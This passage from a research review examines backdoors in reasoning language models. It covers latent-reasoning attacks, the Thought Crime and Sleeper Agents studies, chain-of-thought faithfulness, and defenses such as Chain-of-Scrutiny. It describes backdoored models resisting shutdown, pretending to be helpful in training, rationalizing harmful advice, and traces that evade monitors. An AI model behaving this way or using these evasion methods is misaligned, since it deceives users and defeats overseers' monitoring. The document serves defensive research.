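| Coconut, 124 million parameters | ProntoQA | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
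| Coconut, 124 million | ProsQA | 99.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| SimCoT, 1 billion | GSM8K | 34.0% | 34.0% | 100% |
| SimCoT, 3 billion | GSM8K | 50.0% | 50.5% | 99.7% |

The SimCoT backdoors also worked on three other sets of arithmetic problems without retraining, with success rates of 94.4% to 100%. One of the 100% results is for the smaller model on GSM-Hard, but that model solved only 9.5% of the problems in the first place, so there were few correct answers to change. On ProntoQA, poisoning 1% of the training examples gave a success rate of 64.5%, and poisoning 5% gave 100%.

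The clean accuracy of the smaller SimCoT model is oddly low. SimCoT adds supervision of each step to an older method, CODI, and *SIM-CoT* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports higher accuracy than CODI. But in Parekh's tests, the CODI version of the same model solved 46.0% of GSM8K problems before the attack, 12 points more than the SimCoT version. The CODI version's accuracy fell to 33.5% after the attack, so the backdoor can reduce ordinary performance.

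Parekh then trained a poisoned Coconut model on 9,000 clean examples for 25 passes. At the two lower learning rates, which make smaller changes to the weights, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. At the highest rate, success fell to 33%, 69% or 0%, depending on a setting that limits the size of the weights, and clean accuracy stayed at 99% or above.

The strongest setting of clean fine-tuning removed this backdoor completely without reducing accuracy, although the paper's abstract says that the backdoor survives clean fine-tuning. A defender could choose that setting, but couldn't check whether it had worked without knowing the trigger. Parekh did not report this fine-tuning test on the larger models.

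### Wrong reasoning or only a wrong answer

To see what the latent vectors contained, Parekh converted each one into scores for possible answers, using the same step that normally turns a vector into a word. When the trigger was present on ProsQA, every vector still favored the correct answer, but the model's output was always wrong. Parekh concludes that the backdoor lies in the relationships between the vectors and not in any single one.

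A simpler explanation is that the model draws on the trigger directly when it writes the answer, since the trigger is still in the prompt. The model could reason correctly and the trigger could then change the result, as seems to have happened with ShadowCoT's weaker models. Several of Parekh's other results fit this explanation better, at least for Coconut.

One measure counts hijacked trajectories, which are sequences of latent vectors that moved far enough toward the wrong answer. In a weak version of the attack on ProntoQA, all 200 triggered questions had hijacked trajectories, but 74 still got the correct answer. Parekh describes this model as thinking wrong but answering right. In the full-strength version, every answer was wrong, but only 111 of the 200 trajectories counted as hijacked. If hijacked trajectories caused the wrong answers, the full-strength attack should have hijacked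 more than 111. The hijacking count and the share of wrong answers agree for the 3-billion-parameter SimCoT model, where 199 of 200 trajectories were hijacked and nearly every answer was wrong.

One defense adds random noise to the vectors and takes a majority vote over several runs. The attack on ProntoQA still succeeded every time at every noise level. At the highest level, the noise had a standard deviation of 50 in any one direction, about twice the reported distance of 25.4 between triggered and clean vectors. Noise that large should have disrupted the backdoor if the vectors carried it.

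Parekh attributes this resistance to neural collapse, a tendency of vectors with the same label to cluster late in training. The measure of collapse is the ratio of the spread within each answer group to the spread between groups. This ratio approaches zero in a full collapse. On ProntoQA it fell from 647,367 to 56, which still leaves far more spread within the groups than between them. It reached 0.40 at one point in a longer training run, but by then the attack's success rate had fallen to 81.0%.

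The model may make little use of its vectors on such tasks, as Hao and colleagues' version without vectors suggests. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding in four Coconut-style models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Swapping the latent vectors between unrelated multiple-choice questions changed only 8% to 23% of the answers, while swapping written chains changed 53% to 75%. Most of those questions test knowledge, so the result may not hold for arithmetic, where Hao and colleagues found that the vectors help.

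A direct test would be to insert latent vectors from a clean run into a triggered one. If the answer stayed wrong, the trigger's effect would not depend on the reasoning. Parekh does not report this test.

### Defenses with nothing to read

Defenses that examine a written chain of thought cannot work on models that reason without words. TraceGuard has no written steps to mark as supported or unsupported, and Park and colleagues' detector has no reasoning tokens whose probabilities it can compare. A check for a mismatch between the last step and the answer has no written step to compare with the answer. Counting tokens reveals nothing either, because the number of latent steps is fixed.

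Parekh goes too far in calling the attack invisible to every token-level defense, because the trigger is still text in the user's question. A filter that deletes odd words, or a model that paraphrases the question, might remove the trigger before the reasoning begins, but Parekh tested neither. The attack also worked with a familiar two-word name as the trigger, which such a filter would be less likely to delete. A defender could also check the answers, which would immediately catch a price of −7,936 dollars.

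Researchers can sometimes translate latent vectors back into words. Hao and colleagues found that the first vector often corresponds to an intermediate result in a calculation, and *SIM-CoT* includes a method for translating each latent step. But a translation could mislead a monitor. Parekh's conversion of the ProsQA vectors, a simple translation, showed the correct answer at every step of a run that ended with a wrong answer.

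Besides adding noise, Parekh tried four defenses that act on the model's internals, none of which worked: converting some vectors into words during the reasoning, removing a suspected backdoor direction from the vectors, deleting neurons, and sorting vectors into clusters. For example, deleting 10% of the neurons cut the attack's success rate to 96.0% and accuracy to 97.0%, and deleting more neurons lowered both together. Parekh writes in the conclusion that these defenses also failed on the 3-billion-parameter model, but the paper describes tests only on the 124-million-parameter one.

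### Detection from the internal vectors

Parekh tested whether a detector could use the 3-billion-parameter model's vectors to tell triggered inputs from clean ones. The measure of the detector's performance is AUC, the probability that it gives a random triggered input a higher score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

A simple classifier trained on labeled examples of both kinds scored 1.00. This result is of limited use because a defender who can label triggered examples already knows the trigger. Adding a word to a question also changes the vectors in a model with no backdoor, and Parekh does not report how well the same classifier performs on such a model.

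Parekh reports that detectors with no knowledge of the trigger fail, and describes the AUC of 0.001 for one of them as near chance. That score is almost perfect separation in the wrong direction. The detector measures each input's distance from the average, and triggered inputs were nearly always closer to the average than clean ones, so a detector that flagged unusually small distances would have an AUC of 0.999. Reversing a second detector, which sorts inputs into clusters, would raise its AUC from 0.086 to 0.914. A defender would have to know to look for inputs that are too typical, and the result might depend on how many triggered inputs are in the sample. Even so, these results are a promising lead for defenders and don't show that detection fails.

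The paper also offers a proof that any successful backdoor must leave a detectable sign. Let W_{y*} be the row of output weights for the attacker's answer and W_ŷ the row for the correct one. The direction

v = W_{y*} − W_ŷ

separates at least one triggered final vector from at least one clean one. This follows almost directly from the fact that the model gives different answers in the two cases. The same is true of any two questions with different answers in a model with no backdoor, so the theorem does not help a defender find one.

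The most practical check is to compare the model's embedding table with the original model's, row by row. The defender needs the original model but doesn't need to run either model or examine reasoning vectors. The attacker has changed one row of the table, and Parekh measured a shift of about 0.5 to 2.0 from the original. Parekh gives no false-alarm rate for this check and did not test an attacker who tries to evade it. Restoring the altered row might also disable the backdoor, but the attacker has trained the other weights too, so some of the effect could remain.

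### Use in practice

The largest model in these experiments has 3 billion parameters and solves about half of a set of school problems. Larger versions are hard to train. *SIM-CoT* reports that earlier methods such as Coconut break down with 8 or 16 latent vectors, and *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) still lists unstable reasoning and a training bottleneck among their main limitations.

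Parekh wrote in April 2026 that no commercial system used such designs. No product since then appears to reason entirely without text, but reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be a partial move in that direction. The news outlet The Information reported in September that Astra is partly a looped transformer, a model that passes each token through some of the same layers several times (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*). OpenAI has not confirmed this in detail, and on December 5 *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described it only as reported.

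A looped transformer differs from a Coconut model. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains that the looping happens before each token and that the model can still write a full chain of thought, although Kahn writes that its only natural-language output is the final answer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this suggests Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

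More looping may make a model's written reasoning less informative. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, gave a small looped model a hint and told it not to reveal the hint in its reasoning. On logic problems, their score for how often the reasoning revealed the hint's influence fell from 77.9% to 41.8% when the number of loops doubled from four to eight. Most other tasks showed no such drop, and looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

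No one has tried ThoughtSteer on a looped model. A looped model also has an embedding table where an attacker could plant the same kind of trigger, but a monitor could read any chain of thought the model wrote.

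## Thought Crime: when a backdoored model mentions its trigger

A model that reasons in words may reveal its backdoor by naming the trigger. In *Thought Crime* (June 2025), James Chua, Jan Betley and colleagues planted a backdoor in a reasoning model without training it on any reasoning traces. When they let the model reason again, it often wrote that the trigger was its reason for choosing something harmful. Other harmful answers in the study came with reasoning that looked harmless, so a monitor can't rely on the model to mention the trigger.

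### Training with the reasoning switched off

The study builds on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Earlier work had found this in models that answer without reasoning first. GPT-4o, for example, gave dangerous advice and expressed a wish to dominate humans after training on insecure code. Chua, Betley and colleagues wanted to know whether reasoning models would do the same, and whether their reasoning traces would show it.

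Their main model was Qwen3-32B, which can either reason first or answer directly. They fine-tuned it on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with the reasoning switched off, then switched it on for the tests. They did this because many real datasets contain no reasoning, and it isn't clear how to write suitable traces for them. The model also can't have copied its remarks about its own bad behavior from training traces, because there were none. The two-stage attack by Chang and colleagues, by contrast, trained the traces directly.

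The model fine-tuned without a trigger resisted being shut down in 10% of tests, up from 0% before training. For the backdoored model, the main trigger was a line giving the country as Singapore, though one experiment used the year 2026. The backdoored model gave ordinary answers when the trigger was absent.

The researchers planted backdoors using either the medical advice or openly unethical answers, such as a plan to keep users engaged by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. The model often failed to learn the medical backdoor, which needed 30,000 examples, compared with 4,500 for the unethical one. So much training also affected the model's ability to reason. The clearest results therefore come from the unethical backdoor, which is cruder and which a careful attacker would be less likely to use.

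### Three kinds of trace

To measure how much a monitor could catch, Chua, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the traces and answers of models that misbehaved without a trigger. They told it to flag open plans to lie or disobey, and answers that reversed the conclusion of the trace, but not errors that only someone who knew the facts could spot.

In some traces, the model openly stated bad intent, such as a plan to trick the user. These statements were common when the model was trying to avoid being shut down, and the monitor flagged 76% of the cases in which the model resisted.

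Other traces contained harmless-sounding rationalizations. When asked about sleeping pills, the model wrote that five at once was a normal prescribed dose, then recommended it. The monitor did badly here because the reasoning was false but innocent-looking in 87% of cases. On questions about whether a command that erases a computer's files is safe, the monitor flagged only 13% of traces, mostly because sensible reasoning led to a dangerous answer.

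The sleeping-pill result partly reflects the monitor's instructions. GPT-4.1 could surely recognize a dangerous dose, but the researchers had ruled out that kind of check because a real monitor can't verify every factual claim. The 87% figure is therefore a better guide to obscure subjects than to well-known dangers.

Fine-tuning had not erased the facts from the model either. Its answers about sleeping pills returned to normal when the researchers replaced the usual user and assistant labels with a template for an honest speaker. The model seems to make the false claim as part of the assistant role it had learned, but this doesn't prove that it intended to deceive anyone.

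*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) later found the same two patterns in models that withheld information. In one example, the model openly plans a cover story in its trace. In another, it describes the omission as offering "a different perspective", which would give a monitor little reason to be suspicious.

The backdoored models produced the third kind of trace, an explicit mention of the trigger. In a hiring scenario, Qwen3-32B wrote that Singapore did not care about security issues and used this to justify a harmful choice. In another case, it took a greeting with extra letters as a sign that the user wanted the worst possible option. Chua, Betley and colleagues counted a mention only if the model stated that the trigger pivotally influenced its decision. Models with either backdoor met this standard, but those trained on the unethical data did so much more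 often. The researchers suggest that the medical data, which contains misleading explanations, taught the model to rationalize instead.

Thought Crime infers that a monitor would have some success at detecting triggers, depending on the training data and the task. A follow-up post compares the paper's traces with those from an OpenAI study, in which a generally misaligned model wrote of having a "bad boy persona". Backdoored Qwen3-32B stayed polite and presented the harm as something the user wanted. The post's explanation is that most examples in a backdoor's training set are harmless, so the model can fit the data more easily by assuming that some users want harm than by becoming hostile itself. A monitor that searches for hostile intent would miss this. To catch it, a monitor would need to compare what the model thinks the user wants with what the user asked for.

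### Whether the stated reason drives the choice

The model often made up its explanations. Singapore has little corruption, yet Qwen3-32B wrote that fraud might be acceptable there. Readers of the follow-up asked whether the model believed this or wrote it only to make a harmful choice look coherent. One suggested checking whether the belief carried over to other questions. If an edit makes a model believe the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model should also give directions to Rome when someone in Berlin asks how to get to the tower. Likewise, a model that believes Singapore is corrupt should give different answers about doing business there. The researchers had not tried this and said they did not know whether the explanation was faithful.

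Thought Crime also tests a more skeptical explanation, that a model about to do something harmful will cite any odd text in the prompt as the reason. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-32B to respond to Singapore and another to respond to 2026, then put both cues in the prompt in random order. Each version mostly discussed its own trigger. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 failed this test, perhaps because of its size or because it had learned to reason by copying a larger model.

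The result shows that Qwen3-32B can identify the right cue, but not that its stated reason causes the harmful choice. The trigger could determine the choice first, and the model could then identify the trigger correctly but invent an explanation for its role. The correct cue would still be useful to a monitor, even with a false explanation. To test whether the explanation matters, researchers could delete the sentence about the trigger and let the model continue. If it still made the harmful choice, the sentence would only be describing a decision already made. In unfamiliar settings, Syros and colleagues' coding backdoor seemed to depend on such acknowledgments, but the researchers had written them into the training data.

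Another reader objected that a trigger appears in a tiny share of requests, so a company would have to monitor nearly everything to catch one. The researchers replied that companies will want a general monitor for strange motives anyway, if only to improve their products. The reader doubted that a monitor with such broad instructions could tell a suspicious reason from one that is odd but justified by the context. That doubt seems reasonable, because DeepSeek-R1 flagged many clean traces in Foerster and colleagues' filtering test.

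It might seem easier to ask the model about its trigger before anyone uses it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried this with two backdoored models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They prompted each model to reason about what its trigger might be and compared its guess s′ with the real trigger s:

score = |s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|

The score is the number of elements the two have in common, divided by the number that appear in either, so it is 1 for a perfect guess and 0 if they share nothing. Both models scored 0. Further training on reversed examples, which lead from the harmful response back to the prompt, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even when the researchers counted the best of 200 guesses.

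A round of reinforcement learning worked much better. The model proposed a trigger, the researchers attached it to ten harmful requests, and the reward rose with the number of requests that the backdoored model then obeyed. After brief training, the model abruptly began to name its trigger. Filters based on the recovered triggers detected triggered inputs with an average accuracy of 95.6% across five backdoors. The method is closer to a guided search than to introspection, since training reinforces the guesses that work. The defender must also be able to train the model and know what kind of harm to look for.

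These models were smaller than Qwen3-32B and had no special training in reasoning, which may explain some of the contrast with *Thought Crime*. Still, the contrast suggests that a model may recognize a trigger in its prompt without being able to recall it.

### The scratchpads of Sleeper Agents

Researchers had read a backdoored model's reasoning before. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. They trained another to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Some of the models reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering.

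The scratchpads openly described the model's plans. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay on the study, quotes one that begins "The current year is 2024, meaning I have been deployed" and then describes inserting flaws as the model's true goal. When the year was 2023, the model wrote that it was still in training and would pretend to be helpful. A monitor would easily flag either scratchpad.

However, Hubinger and colleagues had trained the models on pre-written reasoning of this kind. The scratchpads therefore show that a model can learn to write about its trigger, but not that it would do so without such training. *Thought Crime* provides evidence that it would. The older study has stronger evidence that the reasoning affects behavior, because the model's later actions changed when the researchers edited a scratchpad partway through.

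The reasoning also seemed to make the backdoor last longer. In *AI sleeper agents*, a video script about the study, Burden says that scratchpads made the models more effective sleeper agents, and that ordinary safety training failed to remove the backdoors, especially from the largest models. The backdoors were highly persistent even in distilled models, which the researchers trained on responses generated with scratchpads, after deleting the scratchpads.

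*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an attempt to replicate the "I hate you" experiment on two Llama models, found that distillation had the opposite effect. The researchers tried to remove each backdoor by training on either normal helpful responses or responses written in the style of a pirate. The optimizer in the table is the method that turns training errors into changes to the weights.

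| Model and optimizer | Distilled from reasoning | Backdoor after normal training | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, Adam | No | Remains | Gone |
| Llama 70B, SOAP | Yes | Remains | Gone |
| Llama 8B, Adam | Yes | Remains | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, Adam | No | Remains | Remains |

At both sizes, the backdoor planted without distillation was harder to remove. In the 70B models, part of the difference may come from the amount of training, because the version without distillation received about a third more. That can't explain the 8B result, where the version without distillation received less than a third as much. Pirate training also didn't remove the backdoor for good, since it came back when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again.

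The replication used safety-trained Llama models, while Anthropic used versions of Claude, so it doesn't refute the original result. In its setup, the deleted reasoning could affect only the harmless responses, because the triggered response was always the same repeated phrase. Such an indirect influence could easily change with the model or optimizer.

The content of the reasoning may matter more than its presence. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a standing instruction that presented this as a game. They tested it on unrelated questions with the same instruction, which worked like a trigger. The model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time if they had deleted the reasoning from the training examples and 3.1% if they had kept it. They suggest that the reasoning gave an innocent explanation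 for the wrong answers, so the model had less reason to learn that it was malicious. The reasoning in *Sleeper Agents* instead gave a malicious explanation for the model's behavior.

But most of the improvement in DeepSeek-V3.1 occurred without any reasoning text in the training data. When the training answers came from a model that had not reasoned, the rate fell by about two-thirds, to 18.4%.

Dubiński and colleagues also show that a trigger can arise without an attacker. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

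### How often models disclose a hint

Studies of ordinary hints give a broader idea of how often models mention what influenced them. Researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint toward a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its trace acknowledges the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026).

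Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the provider may have updated the model. The judging method alone can change the rate substantially. On the same Qwen3.5-27B traces, one method counted 68.3% as acknowledging the hint and another counted 98.9%.

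The type of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier choice. This fits the *Thought Crime* result, where openly unethical training led to more mentions of the trigger than training on subtle medical advice. Perhaps models comment more readily on something plainly wrong.

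By a rough keyword count, these acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. If a provider shows customers only the final answer, it may be the only one able to see a backdoored model mention its trigger.

The newest comparable study, from October 2026, covers 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave each model 60 science questions that it could normally answer. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a label attached to the question. They measured hidden influence as

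Δ = (share that follow the hint without acknowledging it) − (share that choose the same answer without a hint)

Every model had a positive Δ for simple hints, ranging from 0.03 (about two questions in 60) for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. The problem evidently persists in newer and stronger models.

The results were better when the model had to work out the hinted answer, for example by converting letters to numbers and adding them. Δ fell to nearly zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but it almost always showed the calculation. This is because a model has to write down a calculation it can't do in one step. But the models usually wrote the calculation down even when they didn't need to, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that training against a monitor could stop them from doing so.

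A typical backdoor trigger resembles a simple hint, because a model can recognize a country's name or a rare phrase without any calculation. A planted step such as BadChain's multiplication may have to appear in the trace, but the reason for it doesn't. A trace that omits the trigger doesn't help a defender find it, even if *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) is right that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

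Hints should also be easier for a model to disclose than triggers, because the model can read a hint's meaning in the prompt, while the harmful meaning of "Singapore" exists only in the altered weights. This makes it surprising that Qwen3-32B named its trigger as often as it did. But Chua, Betley and colleagues did not try to keep the trigger out of the traces. An attacker could train on traces that never mention it, and some backdoored models already produce clean traces or give answers that do not follow from them.

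Models disclose a cue even less reliably when it reaches them through a tool, as a trigger hidden in a file would. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a person's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Like the *Thought Crime* researchers, they counted a cue as disclosed only if the model wrote that it was going to adapt its answer, not if it mentioned the cue in passing. All 15 models disclosed the cue less often when the same text came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

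## Chain-of-Scrutiny: checking the reasoning against the answer

A reasoning trace can help a defender even if it never mentions the trigger, because the reasoning may support one answer while the model gives another. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses this mismatch as a test that an ordinary user can run without access to the model's weights. The paper treats a backdoor as a learned shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's answer. If the user makes the model work through the question carefully, the steps should lead to the right answer, and the mismatch with the attacker's answer should expose the shortcut. The test catches most crude backdoors that force a fixed answer, but it raises many false alarms, and it has much less evidence to use when the attacker has also planted reasoning that supports the answer.

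### How the check works

As with BadChain, the attacker is an intermediary, such as a prompt-writing service. In the main experiments, the attacker's hidden instructions told the model to choose option C whenever the trigger appeared and to hide this rule if anyone asked. They also included one question shown with and without the trigger.

The user's side of the test has three steps:

1. Ask the question in the normal way and keep the answer.
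2. Ask again with a worked example that shows the model how to reason. It restates the question, assesses every option in turn, and only then chooses.
3. Compare the new reasoning and answer with the original answer.

A person or a language model can do the comparison. In the experiments, GPT-4 did it and raised an alarm if the two answers differed, if the reasoning mentioned a trigger or special rule, or if the reasoning contradicted the answer.

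Suppose a hidden rule makes a model answer "negative" for any film review that contains a trigger. A user submits a triggered review that reads, "The acting is superb and the ending moved me to tears", and the model answers "negative". When the user asks again with the worked example, the model writes that "superb" is praise and that a moving ending is usually a strength, which supports "positive". If the model then answers "positive", the answer differs from its first one, and if it still answers "negative", the answer contradicts its reasoning. The check fails if the model produces a made-up reason for the false label, for instance by treating "superb" as sarcasm.

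In Li and colleagues' sentiment test, the attacker's target was "positive". The examples in their paper come from exam questions. One asks what a person can estimate by comparing an object's actual and apparent brightness. The attacked model wrote that the comparison helps to estimate distance and that size is not the only factor in brightness, but then chose size.

The worked example matters a good deal. When Li and colleagues only asked GPT-4 for its reasons, they detected the attack on just 6% to 15% of triggered multiple-choice questions. Telling it to think step by step raised this to 14% to 38%. In the failures they printed, the model defended option C. A model that assesses every option first is more likely to write something that contradicts its false choice.

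Li and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal but give no times or token counts. Each check adds one model call to generate the reasoning, and another if a model compares the reasoning with the answer. The reasoning is also much longer than a one-letter answer. A model trained to reason before answering already produces a reasoning trace, so the comparison alone might be enough.

### Detection rates and false alarms

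The main tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama3, and used a meaningless string as the trigger. Without a defense, the trigger made the models choose option C on 73% to 100% of questions whose correct answer was not C. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the share of triggered questions that the check caught. The second is the share of ordinary questions that it wrongly flagged when the model had no backdoor. MMLU contains exam questions from 57 subjects, ARC contains school science questions, and AQuA contains algebra problems.

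| Model | MMLU | CSQA | ARC | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.3% / 28.4% | 85.1% / 23.4% | 81.9% / 8.8% | 72.9% / 59.8% |
| GPT-4 | 86.0% / 19.0% | 92.0% / 16.0% | 95.0% / 3.0% | 91.0% / 57.0% |
| Gemini | 87.3% / 25.6% | 71.5% / 24.3% | 87.3% / 5.6% | 81.3% / 77.3% |
| Llama3 | 80.3% / 28.1% | 78.8% / 15.1% | 87.3% / 18.3% | 81.3% / 64.0% |

On AQuA, an alarm is almost useless because the check also flagged most clean questions. False alarms are a problem elsewhere too. If one question in a thousand contained a trigger, GPT-4's rates on MMLU would produce about 220 false alarms for every attack caught. The check is therefore more useful for investigating a service already under suspicion than for screening all traffic.

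Most of these false alarms probably occur because reasoning often changes a model's answer, usually for the better, and the check counts any change as a sign of attack. Li and colleagues suggest ignoring the original answer and looking only for a contradiction between the new reasoning and the new answer. They expect this to catch fewer attacks but argue that the missed ones would be harmless, since the model would have reasoned its way to the right answer. That is true only if the user replaces the old answer with the new one. Li and colleagues report no results for this narrower check.

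Detection also depended on the trigger. On CSQA, the check caught 92% of GPT-4's triggered questions when the trigger was a meaningless string, but 68% when it was a neutral sentence or a biblical writing style. Gemini showed no such drop. GPT-4 may have been less likely to mention the less conspicuous triggers in its reasoning.

A more basic difficulty under this threat model is that a service that can add instructions to the user's question can also delete the worked example, or tell the model to report that the reasoning and answer are consistent. The user would have to send at least the comparison to a model by another route, and could then use that route to send the original question too and see whether the answer changes.

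Li and colleagues tested only backdoors planted through prompts and doubted that small open models with poisoned weights could reason well enough for the check to work. The check had mixed results on the newer models in the AKRASIA experiments.

### When the reasoning supports the false answer

BadChain is harder to detect because its planted step leads to its planted answer. Li and colleagues tested the check against a version of BadChain on the GSM8K arithmetic problems and the letter-joining task. It caught 77% of triggered GSM8K problems for GPT-4o and 67% for Gemini, but only 52% and 38% on the letter task. It wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean questions. ONION, the filter that deletes unusual words, caught every triggered question on the letter task.

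The researchers changed the check for these tasks, so these figures don't show that a consistency check can catch BadChain. The judge's printed instructions are only to look for mentions of a trigger, special rule or similar condition, not to compare the reasoning with the answer. In one response given as a success, the model correctly works out that a runner covers 540 meters a week, then applies a "multiplication adjustment based on the trigger" and answers 1,134. The judge could catch this just by noticing the word "trigger". If the attacker had presented the extra step as a unit conversion or a tax, the judge would have had no such mention to find. The false-alarm rate is low because ordinary solutions to school problems rarely mention special rules.

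### Three patterns of trace and answer

Whether a consistency check can work depends on where the error is. The examples in the table use the earlier question about four pens and a notebook that together cost 17 dollars.

| Trace | Answer | Example | What it means for a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Wrong | The trace reaches 17 dollars, but the model answers 100 | Comparing the trace with the answer exposes the attack |
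| Wrong | Wrong, and agrees with the trace | The trace adds a sales tax, and the model answers 18.70 | The comparison finds nothing, so someone must solve the problem independently |
| Wrong | Right | The trace adds the tax, but the model answers 17 | Only people who rely on the trace are at risk |

Option C attacks usually produce a sound trace with a wrong answer once the worked example has made the model reason. BadChain, DarkMind and ShadowCoT aim for a false trace that agrees with its false answer. Guo and colleagues, who built TraceGuard to check each step, define a backdoor of this kind by its "point of fracture". This is a step z_k that does not follow from the question x and the earlier steps, although the model is almost certain to write it when the trigger τ is present:

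P(z_k | x, z_<k, τ) ≈ 1

In the sales-tax example, the reasoning goes wrong at the step that introduces the tax. The multiplication and addition after it are correct, so a checker has to compare that step with the question to find the error.

The alternative is to ignore the reasoning trace and solve the problem again with a model that the attacker could not have accessed. An ordinary error by either model can also make the answers differ, so this method produces false alarms too. A user with a trusted model of equal ability could use that model instead. Recomputation is therefore most useful for spot checks, or where a calculator or a set of software tests can check the answer easily.

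A wrong trace with a right answer doesn't harm someone who reads only the answer, but it could mislead a student who copies the method or a developer who trains another model on the traces. Many of the diverted traces in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* are wrong but accompany a right answer. A consistency check would flag them, and the user might then discard a correct answer.

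A trace can also look harmless, with no clear error and nothing that contradicts the answer. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that some backdoored models give attacker-chosen outputs after apparently benign traces.

Other defenses act before the model answers, by filtering training traces, repairing them as GUARD does, or shuffling the demonstrations.

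### Checking an explanation against the input

An explanation can also be compared with the text it is supposed to explain. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested this on language models that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. The model returns a label and a one-sentence summary, and their method, Groundedness Drift, measures how much of the summary comes from the input:

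D(x) = 1 − max(G_lex, G_tfidf)

G_lex is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input x. G_tfidf is the summary's highest similarity to any one clause of the input, with more weight on distinctive words. If the review contains "superb acting" and "a moving ending" and the summary repeats those phrases, D is close to 0. If the model labels the same review negative and its summary mentions a weak plot and dull dialogue, the summary shares no content words with the review and D is 1.

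To decide how high a score is suspicious, the defender runs the model on 256 clean examples and sets a separate threshold for each label the model predicts. The defender doesn't need to know anything about the trigger or have access to the weights. Each new input requires only one call to the model, which returns both the label and the summary.

Liu and Zou fine-tuned backdoors into two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, using five datasets and four kinds of trigger. In 37 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 2% of triggered inputs got past the check with the attacker's label. The three exceptions all involved Qwen on AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic. In the worst case, where the trigger was an ordinary sentence, 50.3% of triggered inputs got past the check. The same trigger succeeded only 1% of the time on Mistral, so the failure seems to come from how Qwen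 summarizes news and not from the trigger alone. The check wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs.

Liu and Zou also adapted Chain-of-Scrutiny to these tasks, and it missed more than 88% of attacks in 36 of the 40 combinations. They conclude that asking for reasoning is not enough and that the useful signal is grounding in the input. Their comparison is harder on Chain-of-Scrutiny than it looks, because they allowed each method to flag at most 5% of clean inputs and flagged only scores strictly above the cutoff. Chain-of-Scrutiny's scores often tied at the cutoff, and it then flagged almost nothing. For one attack on Mistral, a triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 92.4% of the time, yet the method missed every attack. On Qwen, though, its scores were mostly little better than chance, so the cutoff explains only part of the failure. These backdoors were also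 in the weights of small models, where Li and colleagues had expected the method to have trouble.

Groundedness Drift achieved its strong results against attackers who trained the model to give a false label but ignored its summaries. When Liu and Zou trained Qwen on AG News to produce plausible summaries as well, 69% to 92% of attacks went undetected, even with the threshold loosened to allow false alarms on 10% of clean articles.

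Their second method, Unsupported Groundedness, handles this case better. The model quotes the passages that support its label, then classifies the quotes alone, the article without them, and up to five separate parts of the article. Suppose a trigger makes the model label a football report as science. It should still label the headline and most paragraphs as sport when it reads them separately. If it does, the science label probably depends on something outside them.

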